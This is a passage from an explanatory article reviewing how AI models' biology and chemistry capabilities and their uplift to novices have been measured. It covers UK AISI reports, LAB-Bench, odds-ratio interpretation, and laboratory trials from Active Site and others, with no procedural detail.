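| ProtocolQA | Find and fix problems in laboratory protocols | 108 | Worse |
| CloningScenarios | Work through multi-step DNA cloning problems | 33 | Worse, even with tools |

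The tools were a Python interpreter and some standard biology packages. They helped a lot with sequences, probably because a short program can search a long string of DNA letters more reliably than a language model can. They made no clear difference to cloning, but there were only 33 questions, so a modest benefit could have been missed.

These results are compatible with the May finding because the two tests measured different things. The April questions mostly tested knowledge, while LAB-Bench tests whether a model can read a graph, edit a sequence or spot the error in a procedure. US AISI drew the same distinction, noting that models were already at or near expert level on many knowledge benchmarks and that further gains there would reveal little about risk. There was a hint of this in the April test, where models did worse than experts at writing code for laboratory robots. The question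 format does not explain the gap, since multiple choice should be easier for a model than free text.

UK AISI also tested the model's biology capabilities, but wrote that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". It has not released them as a set since, though one result for the same model, about petunias, appeared a few weeks later.

### Long-form tasks

AISI had promised in May to test planning as well as knowledge. In December 2024, *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) described its method. A long-form task asks a model for complete step-by-step instructions for reaching a scientific goal. A good answer is about ten times as long as one to an ordinary test question, and a human expert would need several hours to write it. In the published example, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without the change spreading to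 other plants.

A language model grades each answer from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by specialists. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it, and the grader stops at the first level the answer fails to meet. An answer that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would not work as written. AISI calls an answer that scores 5 or more "feasible". One early omission can give an otherwise excellent answer a low score, so the grader also gives separate partial credits for everything the answer got right.

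The grader rated 86% of answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when human experts checked a small sample of the answers rated feasible, they lowered the scores of more than 70%. Often the grader had accepted a generic component where the rubric required a specific, named one. Pencharz and colleagues do not say how many answers then fell below 5, so the true share of feasible protocols could be a little lower than the published figures or much lower. AISI took the median of ten gradings of each answer, but that does not correct a grader that consistently scores too high.

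The petunia task also had no expert baseline, so nobody knows how a plant scientist would have scored. A written plan also involves no trial and error. Pencharz and colleagues thought that performance on long-form tasks might predict how much a model helps people write plans, but were unsure whether it would predict success in a laboratory. They added that AISI had already run several human uplift studies, but it had published no results from them.

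### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI published some results on 18 December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which pooled two years of tests on more than 30 systems. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report was AISI's first public overview of how the most advanced systems were developing. As in May 2024, AISI did not name the models.

AISI tested scientific knowledge with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts averaged 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry one. AISI reported that models first outperformed biology PhDs in early 2024, that by 2025 the best models exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%, and that their performance in chemistry was catching up.

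That 60% is relative to the experts' score:

$$0.38 \times 1.60 \approx 0.61$$

The best model therefore got about 61% of the biology questions right. Reading the figure as percentage points would give 98%, but AISI's troubleshooting result rules that out. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best systems scored almost 90% higher than experts, who averaged 44%. Adding almost 90 points to 44% would put the score above 100%, so the increase must be relative, which gives a score a little under 84%.

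AISI does not say whether these are the questions from April 2024. Two sets of more than 280 questions would total close to the 600-odd in the May update, but AISI may have rewritten, replaced or regraded many of them since. The experts may also have been different people. They were PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", and AISI's example of an equivalent is four or more years in biosecurity policy, which is not laboratory experience.

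The early 2024 date seems to conflict with AISI's statement in May 2024 that most of its five models performed similarly to experts overall, not better. But the charts in the Trends Report date each model by its first release, and AISI tested later versions of some older models. A score plotted at early 2024 may therefore belong to an improved version from some months later. AISI might also have used different questions or a different baseline.

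AISI also tested models on practical tasks. It first saw models write feasible experimental protocols in late 2024, and confirmed in a laboratory that some of these protocols worked. By mid-2025, models could beat experts at answering a novice's questions about photographs of an experiment. They still struggled to design plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

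### Why 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times as likely

The Trends Report also included the first number from AISI's uplift studies. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery (producing a virus from its genetic material). Those who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. The benefit was therefore very unlikely to be chance.

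Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 20% of people with only the internet succeed. Their odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, and converting back gives

$$p = \frac{1.175}{1 + 1.175} \approx 0.54$$

So the chance of success rises from 20% to 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. At the ends of the confidence interval it would be 41% or 66%. The same odds ratio means different things at different starting points:

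| Chance with internet only | Chance with a model | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

AISI did not publish the success rates, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the truth. It also did not say how many people took part. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* still converted the figure, reporting that models made a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely". That would be nearly right only if very few people succeeded without a model. The article also said that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory. AISI had checked selected AI-written protocols there, but the 4.7 figure is about protocols that people wrote.

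Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI safety evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. In this case, the researchers measured written plans. The result is good evidence that models help novices write better plans, but weaker evidence that those novices could carry them out.

UK AISI wrote only two sentences about laboratory work. It reported that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", which involve handling chemicals and living material, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no numbers and no comparison with people who had no model. Persistence could also explain the second finding, since people who keep asking questions may be more persistent in general.

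### What a high benchmark score leaves open

Six months before the Trends Report, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, examined how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) argued that a model that does badly on benchmarks probably adds little danger, but one that does well might add a lot or almost nothing, because the questions leave out much of the real work, such as manual skill and access to equipment. Models had also reached or passed expert scores on most public biology benchmarks within about two years, so those tests could no longer separate a worrying model from a harmless one.

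Ho and Berg thought the evidence was too weak either to show that models could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon or to rule it out. They largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. They cited AISI's May 2024 test as one of the few that compared several companies' models. They wrote that researchers would probably have to run trials with people in laboratories to answer the sceptics.

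### Novices at a desk

Two larger studies with contrasting results came out in February 2026. The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, took place entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 biology novices for the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some with several leading models and some with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

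Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall effect as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is also an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models as without them.

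Novices did no better with models on one long virology design task. They scored 53% with models and 58% without, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so there was less for a model to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. The novices evidently either didn't get the models' best answers or didn't trust them. A model's own score on AISI's question sets can therefore overstate what a beginner will get from it.

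The sample was also smaller than the total of 57 suggests, because only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets. These ten had no science background, and each worked sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 could program, and most did one long task each. Ten people are enough to detect an effect this large, but not to estimate how it would vary across the population.

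### Novices in a laboratory

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial run for the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. The only human guidance they received was safety training and an introductory course on using models.

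The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

The researchers had expected much higher success rates, and planned the trial around roughly 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result surprised many experts.

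A null result from so few successes is weak evidence of no effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial would therefore have missed an effect of that size about a quarter of the time. It would have missed a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion to about 12%, nearly two times in three.

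The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

- In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded and 55% of those without (p = 0.059). Those with models also got there about six days sooner.
- People with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models did harm, to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

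The upper end of that range makes a fivefold increase in success at this kind of task unlikely with mid-2025 models. Yet Zhang's novices, using many of the same models, more than tripled their accuracy on written tasks. The two studies used different people and tasks, but the age of the models cannot explain the difference in results.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People with models lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped. Unlike AISI, Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier model use was associated with more success in cell culture, the only task where enough people succeeded to check. AISI has not published enough about its studies for anyone to work out why the results differ.

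In a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, staff with no laboratory experience attempted a basic genetic engineering task in bacteria. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also found no significant benefit from a model, but with about ten participants, the trial could have detected only a very large one.

### Bad hands or bad advice

The models may have done so little for Active Site's novices because the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing the work and cannot easily put into words. Or the models' advice may have been wrong. Bad advice could disappear with the next release, but a lack of tacit knowledge should ease only slowly as models get better at answering questions.

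There is now fair evidence that bad advice from the models was at least part of the reason. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, so people with models ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a review of the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. A repeat of the trial today might therefore find a larger effect, but nobody has published one, and beginners may still fail to follow better advice correctly.

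The cell culture result also counts against relying too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their own laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because some forms of misuse would take only basic skills.

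All of these trials studied novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and suggests that the size of the uplift may depend on what the user already knows. A trained scientist moving into a neighbouring field can ask better questions than a beginner and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, so they might gain more, but they would also need less help.

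### Chemistry, and AISI's work since December 2025

These uplift studies were all in biology, although chemistry made up a large part of the April 2024 test. Work on chemistry has continued mainly through question sets. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, October 2026) presents a benchmark that Scale AI developed with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests whether models recognise harmful intent in chemistry questions that could equally come from a legitimate scientist.

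The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists only two posts from its chemistry and biology team since the Trends Report, both dated 26 October 2026 and both about specialised biological AI tools rather than chatbots. In one, AISI found that removing hazardous data before training was an effective safeguard for openly released protein models, but that further training might undo it. The other, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), tests whether AI agents can re-create such tools when their developers have published only some of the details. If they can, withholding the rest offers less protection. Neither post updates the question-set scores, so AISI's latest published comparison with human experts covers models released up to October 2025.
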